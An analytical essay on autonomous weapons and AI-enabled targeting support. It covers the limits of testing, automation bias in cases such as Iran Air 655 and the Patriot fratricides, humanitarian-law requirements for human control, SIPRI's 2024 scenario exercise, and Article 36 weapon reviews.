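The verification tools can be wrong too. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. One set of problems contains only false properties, with counterexamples that are hard to find, so any tool that reports a proof for one of them probably has a bug. An army that relied on such a tool's proof about a weapon would also need to check the tool.

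### Bounded tasks

No one tests a rifle in every possible battle, and a weapon with a narrow job does not have to work everywhere. If engineers can reduce the 20 conditions in the earlier example to six, only 15,625 combinations remain. A simulator that takes one second per combination can run them all in under four and a half hours.

SIPRI largely agrees. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that existing methods can work for systems that do not learn in use and operate in predictable conditions. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) pointed out in the joint SIPRI–ICRC study *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that militaries had used autonomous weapons for highly constrained tasks for decades. They accepted that such weapons could be safe and reliable without direct human supervision if the environment was known in advance, highly predictable or controllable. The situation also had to either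 be unambiguous, with no friendly troops or protected people whom the weapon could mistake for targets, or leave the enemy no chance to use decoys and other tricks.

The Phalanx gun comes close to meeting these conditions when it fires at missiles over open water. Few other objects move like these missiles, and the navy can warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay away. A munition that searches for trucks in a town meets almost none of the conditions. The practical disagreement is therefore mainly about which military tasks are bounded enough to test, and whether they will stay bounded during a war.

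Engineers can build some of the boundaries into the weapon. A munition might shut itself down after 20 minutes or when it leaves a marked area. The code for such a limit can be short and precise enough for a formal proof, even if the target recognition is not. Runtime assurance relies on the same idea, but the monitor that enforces a limit can enforce only what it can measure. If an enemy feeds false satellite-navigation signals to the munition, the software may keep it inside the wrong area. The proof would still be correct, because accurate position data was one of its assumptions.

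A proof about the boundary also doesn't establish who is inside it. Someone has to judge whether civilians are likely to be there, and legal reviewers may make their approval depend on such conditions. The statistical bound assumes that the weapon will meet the same mix of situations in use as in the trials. An enemy who discovers that a decoy fools the software will use it as often as possible, so a failure that occurred once in 3,000 trials could occur in most attacks. Boulanin and colleagues expect unpredictability to remain a problem however capable the systems become, and think that in most foreseeable combat a human would at least have to supervise.

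Weak test evidence may not keep a weapon out of service. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote a 2010 report by the US Air Force's chief scientist, which found that without suitable methods, only "relatively low levels of autonomy" could be certified. But they also report that pressing demand led the Air Force to deploy the Predator drone after it had failed its operational tests. Human crews flew the Predator remotely, so its failure did not involve autonomous targeting.

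## What studies of operators and incidents show about human control

When engineers cannot test a weapon in every situation, militaries usually rely on a person who can stop it. Boulanin and Verbruggen warned in 2017 that this person can fail too, and that more automation can make this more likely. They cited three problems from research on how people supervise machines.

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means operators accept the machine's output without checking it. They are more likely to do this when they think the machine is reliable and when they have other work to do. In the worst case that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, an operator accepts a target-recognition system's label without looking for contrary evidence and attacks friendly troops or an unlawful target.

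Operators can also trust a system too little. If they have seen many false alarms or find the display confusing, they may ignore correct information or override the machine for no good reason.

Operators lose awareness when they go from controlling a system to supervising it. A pilot who steers a drone by hand usually knows what it is doing, but someone who only watches may have to work that out in the middle of an emergency. Vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes, a figure that Boulanin and Verbruggen take from Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force. The figure does not measure how large the decline is.

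Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Extra warnings may keep an operator from relying too much on the machine, but the operator learns to ignore them if most are false alarms. Better target recognition may also weaken the human check behind it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

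These problems also limit how many weapons one person can supervise. In 2017 several people typically controlled each unmanned aircraft, and two controlled each ground vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen cited field research that found it premature and potentially unsafe to put one person in sole charge of even one vehicle.

### Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship used the Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Aegis correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, who were under stress and expecting an attack, mistook the airliner for a descending combat aircraft. They cite this as an example of under-trust.

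The Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports these facts. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending. Fogarty's report suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of data had played a major part. It also said that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

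It is less clear that the crew distrusted the system. They seem to have misread or misreported what Aegis showed them, rather than decided it was wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) go further than SIPRI, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. But Aegis supplied only the altitude and the code, and the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. The case better fits another of Boulanin and Verbruggen's conclusions, that supervision can itself cause problems if the crew lacks training or the display is too complex for an emergency.

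During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of the American Patriot air defence missile system shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Boulanin and Verbruggen use these cases to illustrate loss of awareness. Their evidence is, as they acknowledge, an "illustrative anecdote": John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory says the general in charge described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

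The official inquiries point more towards over-reliance. Britain's inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and its training had emphasised quick reactions and trust in the system. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot operations were largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust the software, and that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly. A more vigilant operator might not have saved the Tornado, since the screen would still have shown a missile.

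The airliner shot down in 1988 might have been saved if the crew that fired on it had trusted the system's data more, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted its system too much. Telling operators to trust the system more, or less, would therefore have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Operators need to know when the system is likely to be wrong. The incidents also cannot show how often supervisors fail, because there is rarely an inquiry when an attentive crew decides not to shoot down an aircraft.

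### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can measure how often people follow bad advice, because the researchers know which advice is bad. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The people in the 2022 group were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

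Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation.

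When the AI gave wrong advice in those rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), and the civilians 18.2 per cent of the time (15.0 to 21.3). Kahn and colleagues also report figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are lower because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

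The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description made little difference to the civilians.

Military training may not be the reason for the gap, because the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remains when the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that training caused the gap. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The survey also took a median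 of 12 minutes, too short to reveal much about vigilance over a long shift.

The paper's conclusion that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice is also doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. They say they looked at advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their analysis seems to include nearly all the cadets' easier trials with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The cadets completed about 1,180 easier trials, and AI advice should have appeared in four-ninths of them, or about 524, while the analysis covers 516. If it includes trials in which the AI agreed, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The figures for wrong advice would also be too low, because a participant who was already wrong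 could not switch to the wrong answer.

The civilians came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports that over-reliance was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and weaker among those who knew a lot. A short introductory course could therefore lead operators to rely on AI too much.

Research outside the military gives some reason to expect less automation bias from professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no expertise or stake in the task. When experts did realistic work, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

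But professionals are also susceptible to automation bias. In a flight-simulator experiment in 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

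### SIPRI's comparison of weapons and advice

The West Point cadets were using a simple form of decision support, not supervising a weapon that could fire on its own. Blanchard and Bruun compare the two for SIPRI in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the results. An autonomous weapon system works only in the mission phase, while an AI-enabled decision support system can contribute to all four, although its use in setting goals is probably still more aspiration than reality.

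| | AWS | AI-DSS |
|---|---|---|
| Human–machine interaction | Users judge the likely effects before they activate the weapon, which then needs no further input | Users interpret the software's output and decide what to do |
| Path from error to harm | Direct: a weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it | Indirect: a person must believe the mistake and act on it |
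| Use of force | The weapon carries out a decision that people made in general terms, such as a type of target | A person makes the particular decision to attack |

The two kinds of system need different safeguards. Militaries can limit where, for how long and against what an AWS operates, and can give an operator a way to stop it. With an AI-DSS, the main safeguard is the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard its output.

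The indirect path is safer only if the user does this. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can turn an AI decision-support system into a de facto autonomous weapon system, with an operator who passively approves its recommendations. Users may also be unable to correct omissions. If the software shows them a military depot but leaves out the school next door, they can reject the depot as a target but have no obvious reason to ask about a school. The West Point experiment could not measure errors of this kind because participants only reacted to advice.

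The boundary between AWS and AI-DSS can also depend on the firing mode, since the Patriot needs its operator's decision to fire in manual mode but not in auto-fire mode. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that any strict division between the two is partly a policy choice. They drew on earlier research and consulted experts but did not observe operators, so they can explain how an error could lead to an attack but not how often this happens.

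They consider three ways for governments to respond:

- **Add AI-DSS to the existing talks on AWS.** Diplomats could draw on a decade of work on human control. But the GGE has mostly avoided rules for particular technologies, and AI-DSS have many uses besides targeting. The talks would either cover only the few systems that most resemble AWS or risk becoming superficial.
- **Start a separate process.** This could also deal with surveillance and human rights, but it would take time and money. It might also produce rules that conflict with those for AWS. A Patriot crew could then move from one set of rules to another by changing modes.
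- **Take no specific approach.** States could discuss military AI in general and expect the results to influence AI-DSS too. This would be flexible, but the results would probably lack detailed measures against the particular risks of AI-DSS.

Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of these options, and that the choice depends on what states are willing to do. They recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process. *When Algorithms Go to War*, a statement from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, goes further than all three. It calls for a moratorium on AI systems for the use of force, including decision support, until international rules and effective safeguards exist.

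### Claims and denials about recent wars

Much of the concern about AI-DSS comes from Israel's war in Gaza. According to press reports, a system called Gospel recommends targets, Lavender lists suspected militants, and "Where's Daddy?" uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person is at a particular place.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Some said they spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

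Kahn and colleagues give a third version, based on a *Washington Post* report from December 2024. They think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders made an important decision before anyone reviewed an individual name. Lowering the required confidence adds names to the list, and more of them will probably be wrong, however carefully analysts review them.

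None of the three accounts includes records that would let outsiders check the reviews. Blanchard and Bruun use "reportedly" when they describe how Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" work. They write that humans formally authorise strikes based on Gospel's recommendations, but that the system is reportedly designed to move quickly from recommendation to attack. The dispute is therefore more about how well people checked the targets than about whether they approved them.

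Other militaries also use decision support. Kahn and colleagues report that Ukraine uses systems such as Delta and Kropyva to combine sensor data and provide recommendations. The US military reportedly made extensive use of its Maven Smart System in the 2026 war against Iran, and information reached commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. In earlier use of Maven, a US Army corps with 20 people working on targeting reportedly matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. These figures suggest that the software saves time and staff, but they don't measure how many mistakes the remaining staff catch.

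### What "approved by a human" records

A hypothetical example shows how little an approval can reveal. Suppose that software makes 1,000 target recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and that human reviewers must approve each one before an attack. The reviewers approve all 900 correct ones.

If the reviewers catch 30 of the errors, they approve 970 targets, of which 70 (7.2 per cent) are wrong. If they catch 90, they approve 910 targets, of which 10 (1.1 per cent) are wrong. The weaker team lets through seven times as many mistakes, but in both cases every attack is recorded as "approved by a human".

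The number of rejections would help a little, since one team rejected 30 recommendations and the other 90. But a team that rejected 90 at random would catch only nine of the errors on average. It would approve 910 targets, as many as the careful team, but 91 of them would be wrong.

Review times are also incomplete evidence of human control. A thousand reviews take less than six hours at 20 seconds each and about 167 hours at ten minutes each. A reviewer who spent only 20 seconds probably didn't check much, but even a ten-minute review may have covered the wrong things.

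Telling the teams apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Kahn and colleagues knew this at West Point because they had written the advice themselves. A military could similarly plant false recommendations in an exercise, but reviewers who expect them may be more careful than they would be in a war.

A genuine record of approval shows that a person had the formal power to refuse, and it identifies someone investigators can question. It does not show that this person had enough time and information to notice a mistake, or would have dared to stop the attack. The record can be even less informative for a weapon that fires unless its supervisor intervenes, because if the supervisor does nothing, the log may look the same whether they judged the attack to be right or were looking away.

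## What law and scenarios require of human control

Nobody approves each attack by an autonomous weapon system (AWS), so human control has to come from what people do before the weapon fires and from their ability to stop it. A 2020 study by Boulanin and colleagues for SIPRI and the ICRC describes what that control might consist of in practice.

A soldier who fires a rifle picks the target, the place and the moment, but one who launches an autonomous munition picks only a type of target, a search area and a period of time. The munition attacks when its sensors detect something that fits its target profile, the stored description of what it may attack. Because its surroundings trigger the attack, the soldier may not know at launch which target it will hit, or where or when.

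This creates three difficulties under IHL. First, sensor measurements can't replace the value judgements the law requires. No formula converts expected civilian deaths into the same unit as military advantage, so a person has to decide whether the harm would be excessive. Second, whether a target is lawful depends on context. A house occupied by enemy troops usually stops being a lawful target when they leave, although it may look the same to a camera. Third, attackers must limit a weapon's effects, which they can do only if they can foresee them.

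Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when someone activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. If they are right, a person who launches a munition that will operate for two hours must be able to judge, at launch, what it might do throughout that time.

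### Three types of control

Developers and users can restrict the weapon itself. They can limit its target profile to objects that civilians do not use, such as warships or incoming missiles, and mark schools and hospitals as places it must not strike. They can also confine it to a small area, shorten its flight, choose a smaller warhead, or add a fail-safe that makes it self-destruct or return if it malfunctions.

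Users can also control the environment. Navies can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio. On land, armies can put up barriers and signs, or use the weapon only where there are no civilians. These measures can fail badly, as they did with landmines. The fences and warning signs that armies relied on did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 a treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

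Finally, people can supervise the weapon while it operates. They need training, a working radio link, a view of the target and its surroundings, enough time to call off an attack, and enough staff. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for staffing unmanned vehicles: one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21.

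Boulanin and colleagues expect most situations to require all three types of control, in varying proportions. If the enemy can jam the radio link, for example, users may lose the ability to supervise and need stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. Whatever the combination, users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where it is used, and the use of force must reflect their own judgement and intent. Such limits might be enough without supervision against some objects, but supervision or direct control would probably always be necessary against people, since a soldier can surrender at any moment.

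These conclusions come from legal and ethical analysis, existing military practice and a two-day workshop in 2019, not from trials of the measures. Boulanin and colleagues also oversimplify existing practice. They write that all existing AWS operate under direct human supervision, but they also describe landmines as an early form of AWS that nobody can supervise. The ICRC (2026) says more cautiously that militaries "often" supervise AWS and generally use them where there are no civilians, against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. It warns that these limits on locations and targets are loosening.

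### Who must judge, and who answers

SIPRI followed the joint study with three legal studies. The first, SIPRI (2021), examined the limits that IHL already sets and whether the resulting duties fall on states, individuals or both. IHL forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective and weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, but it does not forbid autonomy as such. Its rules on precautions bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack.

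Developers, commanders and operators make their judgements at different times. A developer may define the target profile years before a war, without knowing whether refugees will be on the road beside a tank that matches it. A commander later chooses the area and duration from current intelligence, and whoever activates the weapon needs to know that this intelligence is still accurate. Boulanin and colleagues insist that earlier decisions cannot replace judgement about the specific attack.

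How much the law requires at each stage is less clear. Bruun (2021) argued that states may need to clarify this. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) still found parts of the law unclear or disputed.

The remaining study, SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), covers what happens after a violation. SIPRI researchers wrote in a 2023 post for the ICRC that the international talks had treated this subject only superficially, although states have a legal duty to prevent and suppress violations.

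Suppose a munition built to attack trucks with mounted guns hits a farmer's truck carrying a water pump and kills the farmer. The death does not by itself prove that the attack was unlawful, because investigators must first establish what the attackers knew and which precautions were feasible. If the army broke the law, its state is responsible, whichever soldier or official made the mistake.

Convicting an individual is harder. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge. The engineer who chose the training images did not intend to kill a farmer, the commander trusted a test report, and the operator followed the commander's orders. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a munition cannot commit a crime, so its mistake alone does not make them liable in this way. A state can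 therefore be responsible for an unlawful attack for which no court could convict anyone.

In the legal studies, "traceability" means the ability to recognise a violation, examine it and attribute responsibility for it. In the farmer's case, investigators would need to know who defined the target profile, which software version the munition carried, how it had performed in tests and who chose the search area. An explanation of why the software mistook the pump for a gun would help them understand the error but would not identify who had accepted the risk.

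### The 2024 scenario exercise

When diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in general, they often have different weapons in mind, and they tend to answer that it depends on the context. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports on an attempt to avoid this problem by giving experts the same fictional weapons to judge at a meeting in Stockholm on 22–23 January 2024. For each weapon, the experts first said whether it was acceptable, acceptable with limits or off-limits, and whether their reasons were legal, ethical, operational or political. They then read about a mission and chose the control measures it would need.

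According to SIPRI, 25 military lawyers and government policy advisers took part, along with experts from civil society, universities and the ICRC. Bruun thanks only 22 participants by name in the report and does not explain the difference. The report gives no vote counts, so "half" can only be estimated as roughly a dozen people.

The Alpha-100, a fictional loitering munition, searches for tanks across 20 square kilometres for up to two hours. Its software follows written rules about shape, heat and height. The Beta-100 attacks people and flies for up to 20 minutes. Both can operate without a radio link, and each has variations.

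| Case | Broad agreement | Main split |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks, no civilians in the area | Most accepted it | Some would allow only large, stationary targets, and a few objected to attacks on crewed tanks |
| Pick-up trucks with mounted guns, civilians possibly present | Everyone wanted much stricter controls | More than half would never allow AWS to attack objects that are lawful targets only because of how the enemy uses them |
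| Populated areas in general | Users need to know how civilians are moving | Whether such use is ever acceptable |
| Machine learning that stops before use | Users must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects | About half would ban it |
| Soldiers in trenches | Participants who accepted it wanted very strict limits | An even split on whether to allow it |
| Civilians taking part in the fighting, identified by weapon and body language | Everyone rejected it | A few might reconsider if the weapon judged actions such as firing |

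Opponents of use in populated areas argued that a commander's estimate of civilian harm could quickly go out of date. Others replied that stricter limits on time and area could deal with this, and that an important target might justify more risk. The United States has argued in the talks that an accurate weapon with a small warhead may endanger fewer civilians than the alternatives.

Opinion remained divided over machine learning, even though the technique raised the Alpha's accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent. Opponents thought users would understand the weapon less well and therefore have less control over its effects. Supporters thought limits on the time and area of an attack could compensate.

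Many participants called 85 per cent accuracy too low in any context. But the figure means little on its own, because it does not show whether the software misses tanks or mistakes other vehicles for tanks. Suppose it recognises 85 per cent of tanks and correctly dismisses 85 per cent of other vehicles. In an area with ten tanks and no other vehicles, it would mark 8.5 tanks on average. If the area also held 100 civilian vehicles, it would mark 15 of them too, and almost two-thirds of its targets would be civilian. At 95 per cent, the share would still be about a third. This supports the participants who judged accuracy together with the environment, and it shows why it matters to keep civilians out of the area.

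An average error rate can also hide bias, meaning errors that affect some people more than others. SIPRI held its workshop on bias in military AI in 2025, after this exercise, but the Beta-100 shows why bias matters for the rule of distinction. The weapon looks for armed people in uniform, and its developers trained it on images of saws, shovels and video cameras so that it would not mistake these for weapons. Farmers using a tool missing from those images might be at much greater risk. If the software wrongly marked 20 per cent of 100 such farmers and 1 per cent of 900 other civilians as targets, its average error rate would be 2.9 per cent, but the farmers would suffer more than two-thirds of the errors. Since distinction protects every civilian, a low average would not excuse an army that knew about this disparity.

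The same problem affects soldiers who can no longer fight, whom IHL also protects. The Beta-100 recognises surrender by arms held above the head, a gesture that a soldier with a broken arm may be unable to make. Some participants doubted that developers could ever turn the signs of surrender or injury into reliable data. Others argued that the user, not the weapon, has to assess whether a soldier is protected, and that the law allows some delay between the assessment and the strike.

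### What the exercise supports

Bruun acknowledges several limitations. Most participants were IHL lawyers, who often mentioned ethical concerns but rarely explained them. Participants with more resources could prepare better. Some people also fear that discussing limits on a weapon makes the weapon seem acceptable.

Another problem is that the first variation of the Alpha-100 makes four changes at once. It adds machine learning, raises the accuracy, makes the weapon deactivate itself near civilian objects and moves it to a place where civilians may be present. An expert who changed their mind could have done so for any of these reasons. Participants also received the accuracy rates as facts, while a real commander would have to decide whether to believe them. At most, the exercise shows what a selected group would accept on paper, not what their governments would agree to or whether the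 controls would work in combat. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has since published a collection of scenarios for states to use, which Puscas (2026) describes in *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*.

Bruun suggests basing a two-tiered approach on human agency, which she defines as users' ability to reasonably anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects. The first tier would prohibit weapons and uses that make such agency impossible in all circumstances. She finds most agreement on banning software that keeps learning how to recognise targets after activation. Such a ban would restrict states little at present, because most known military systems with machine learning stop learning before use. None of the fictional weapons learned after activation either. Participants were about as firmly opposed to weapons that target civilians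 taking part in the fighting, but Bruun does not list these as candidates for a ban.

The second tier would set limits and requirements for other AWS. Users would have to know what triggers the weapon, how often it fails in different conditions and how civilians move in and around the target area. States would have to assign clear roles to everyone involved, from the people who label training data to commanders. Limits could apply to combinations of targets, environments and technical features. The CCW already has a rule of this kind, which forbids attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on military targets among concentrations of civilians.

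### One mission through the three types of control

In the Alpha-100 mission, a state wants to destroy enemy tanks in an unpopulated combat zone. Nobody has seen civilians there since the war began, but the enemy may jam the radio link. Bruun's template covers which controls the mission needs, but not how anyone would know that the army kept to them. So the evidence in the right-hand column is, like the ten-minute limit, an illustration rather than a SIPRI proposal.

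| Type of control | Measure | What would show that the army kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Attack only listed types of armoured vehicle | A saved copy of the target library and software loaded before launch |
| Weapon | Stay inside 20 square kilometres | The mission file and a radar track of the flight |
| Weapon | Fly for ten minutes instead of two hours | Recorded times of launch and of impact or self-destruction |
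| Weapon | Use a warhead with a three-metre blast radius | The munition's issue record and pictures of the damage |
| Weapon | Self-destruct on leaving the area | Test results for the installed version, and wreckage if it happened |
| Environment | Launch only if no civilians are in or near the area | Time-stamped drone footage of the area and the roads leading to it |
| Environment | Close those roads and warn civilians | Patrol logs, photographs of barriers and recordings of warnings |
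| Human–machine interaction | Supervise the munition and be able to call off the attack | A log of the radio link, the operator's display and all commands |
| Human–machine interaction | Use only a trained crew | The duty roster and the crew's exercise results |

The measures support one another. A circle of 20 square kilometres has a radius of about 2.5 kilometres, so a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could drive from the edge to the centre in two and a half minutes. It could arrive from up to 120 kilometres away during a two-hour flight, but from no more than ten kilometres away during a ten-minute one. The ten-minute limit therefore greatly reduces the area the army has to watch for approaching civilians.

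The records are weakest for the flight. The munition destroys any onboard log when it explodes, and jamming can stop it from transmitting one. The surviving records mostly show how the army prepared the attack. Even complete records would not rule out an unlawful outcome. The Alpha-100 cannot recognise humans, so if a tank crew climbed out to surrender, the munition could kill them while staying within every limit on target, area and time. A supervisor might see them and call off the attack, but only if the radio link still worked.

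### Whether the law requires a human role

Some lawyers reject the idea that IHL requires any particular human role. They argue that the law regulates what an attack does and whether the attacker took feasible precautions, so users would need less control over a machine that could distinguish targets better than a person. At the 2019 workshop, participants who took this view saw technology as the only limit on autonomy.

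International humanitarian law does not require anyone to watch a weapon throughout an attack, and Boulanin and colleagues accept that supervision may be unnecessary in narrow circumstances. But the rules on precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so people still have to make the judgements on which an attack depends. They must also cancel it if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, which may never happen if nobody can observe the attack. The law does not clearly settle when an army may choose a weapon that leaves it unable to do so.

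Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge this dispute and recommend that states clarify how far their control measures follow from existing law. Both sides at the workshop accepted all three types of control as a practical minimum. But people who see these controls only as a remedy for poor technology could drop them once it improves. States that want permanent limits would probably have to agree on a new rule.

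Another objection is that context-dependent control is too vague to apply. Eklund, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for Sweden's defence research agency, found that definitions of the concept differ but share elements such as understanding the weapon and its environment and being able to intervene. Soldiers already apply vague legal standards, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm. Still, the even split over the trench scenario shows that experts can apply similar principles to the same facts and reach opposite conclusions.

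A more concrete test might be to count the sources of unpredictability. Bruun names three: software that uses machine learning, targets that are not military by nature, and places where civilians may be present. Most participants had serious doubts about a weapon when more than one of these applied. The original Alpha-100 mission has none, and most participants accepted it. The attack on gun trucks has all three. The trench mission has two, because the Beta-100 uses machine learning and attacks people, yet about half of the participants would have allowed it under strict limits. States could use the count to identify cases that need closer attention, but they would still have to decide which combinations to prohibit.

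## What a state can check in its own weapons

Limits like those in the Alpha-100 mission are easiest to impose before an army buys the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a weapon review when a party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. A means of warfare can be equipment that isn't itself a weapon. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin 2015) gives the example of a surveillance system that supplies information for targeting. On that reading, some AI decision-support systems would need a review too.

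Boulanin divides the legal assessment into three steps. Reviewers first look for a specific ban, such as the one on blinding lasers. If there is none, they apply the general rules against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately or do severe and lasting damage to the environment. For an autonomous weapon, they should also ask whether it can comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. If no rule settles the matter, they turn to the Martens Clause, which refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon can be unlawful under that clause alone.

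Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, so the armed forces have to describe the expected use precisely.

### Who reviews, and on what evidence

For the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), nine governments answered a questionnaire about their weapon review procedures. In the Netherlands, a working group investigates the weapon, a commission gives advice and the defence minister makes a binding decision. Sweden has an independent delegation of lawyers, doctors, military officers and weapons engineers, but it can only advise. Belgium's commission includes a military doctor, and its advice is not binding either, though the armed forces usually follow it. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but its policy has required reviews since 1974, and each military service reviews its own weapons.

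A review can end in approval, approval with conditions or refusal. The Dutch commission has approved very few weapons without conditions. It puts the conditions into operating instructions or orders that bind the armed forces. It also warns applicants early if a refusal is likely, so that they can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. The number of formal refusals may therefore understate how often a review stops a purchase.

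Reviewers start with the manufacturer's technical description and the military's account of how it will use the weapon. They may also have test results, medical opinions and reports from other countries. American officials often attend the tests. Dutch reviewers never accept a private manufacturer's assurance that its product is lawful, but they may rely on its technical data if they have reason to trust the company.

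Dutch reviewers do not usually assess reliability as part of the legal review, because the procurement process already deals with it. This makes sense for a rifle, because jamming does not change its target, but target-recognition software that fails may select a civilian vehicle. The reviewers can consider reliability data if they receive it, and they would need to do so for such software.

### How many states do this

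According to Boulanin, 12 to 15 states were known to have a review mechanism in 2015, when the protocol had 174 parties. The press release for his study, SIPRI's *Implementing Article 36 weapon reviews in the light of increasing autonomy*, gives the looser figure of "fewer than 20". Both figures amount to roughly a tenth of the parties or fewer. SIPRI does not appear to have published a newer count. In 2018 Netta Goussac, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, said that few states had ever developed a review procedure, according to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018).

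The count covers only known review mechanisms, so it doesn't show how many reviews states carry out. Switzerland reviewed weapons, though not systematically, before it had a formal procedure in 2007, and other states may do the same without disclosing it. A state with a mechanism may not use it for every weapon or software update.

### What autonomy adds to the work

SIPRI's 2015 study came out of a two-day seminar in Stockholm with officials from France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The German foreign ministry paid for it. In September 2017, 75 experts attended a larger SIPRI conference, according to VU Amsterdam's *SIPRI conference on Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*. In *Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) concluded from the conference that AI and robotics, cyberwarfare and human enhancement cause similar difficulties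 for reviewers, despite their technical differences.

These sources are good evidence of review procedures and of what experienced reviewers worry about. They are much weaker evidence of how well states review weapons, because governments described their own systems and SIPRI did not examine a sample of completed reviews. The descriptions can also contain mistakes. The 2015 study dates Germany's review group to March 2005, and the compendium to March 2015.

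Boulanin found that automated weapons are hard to review partly because the lawfulness of their attacks depends heavily on whether the software works as intended, which lawyers can't judge without engineers. Complex software has millions of lines of code, so reviewers may need engineers to test it while developers are still writing it. When a weapon relies on satellites or ground radar, reviewers also have to consider what it will do if those fail.

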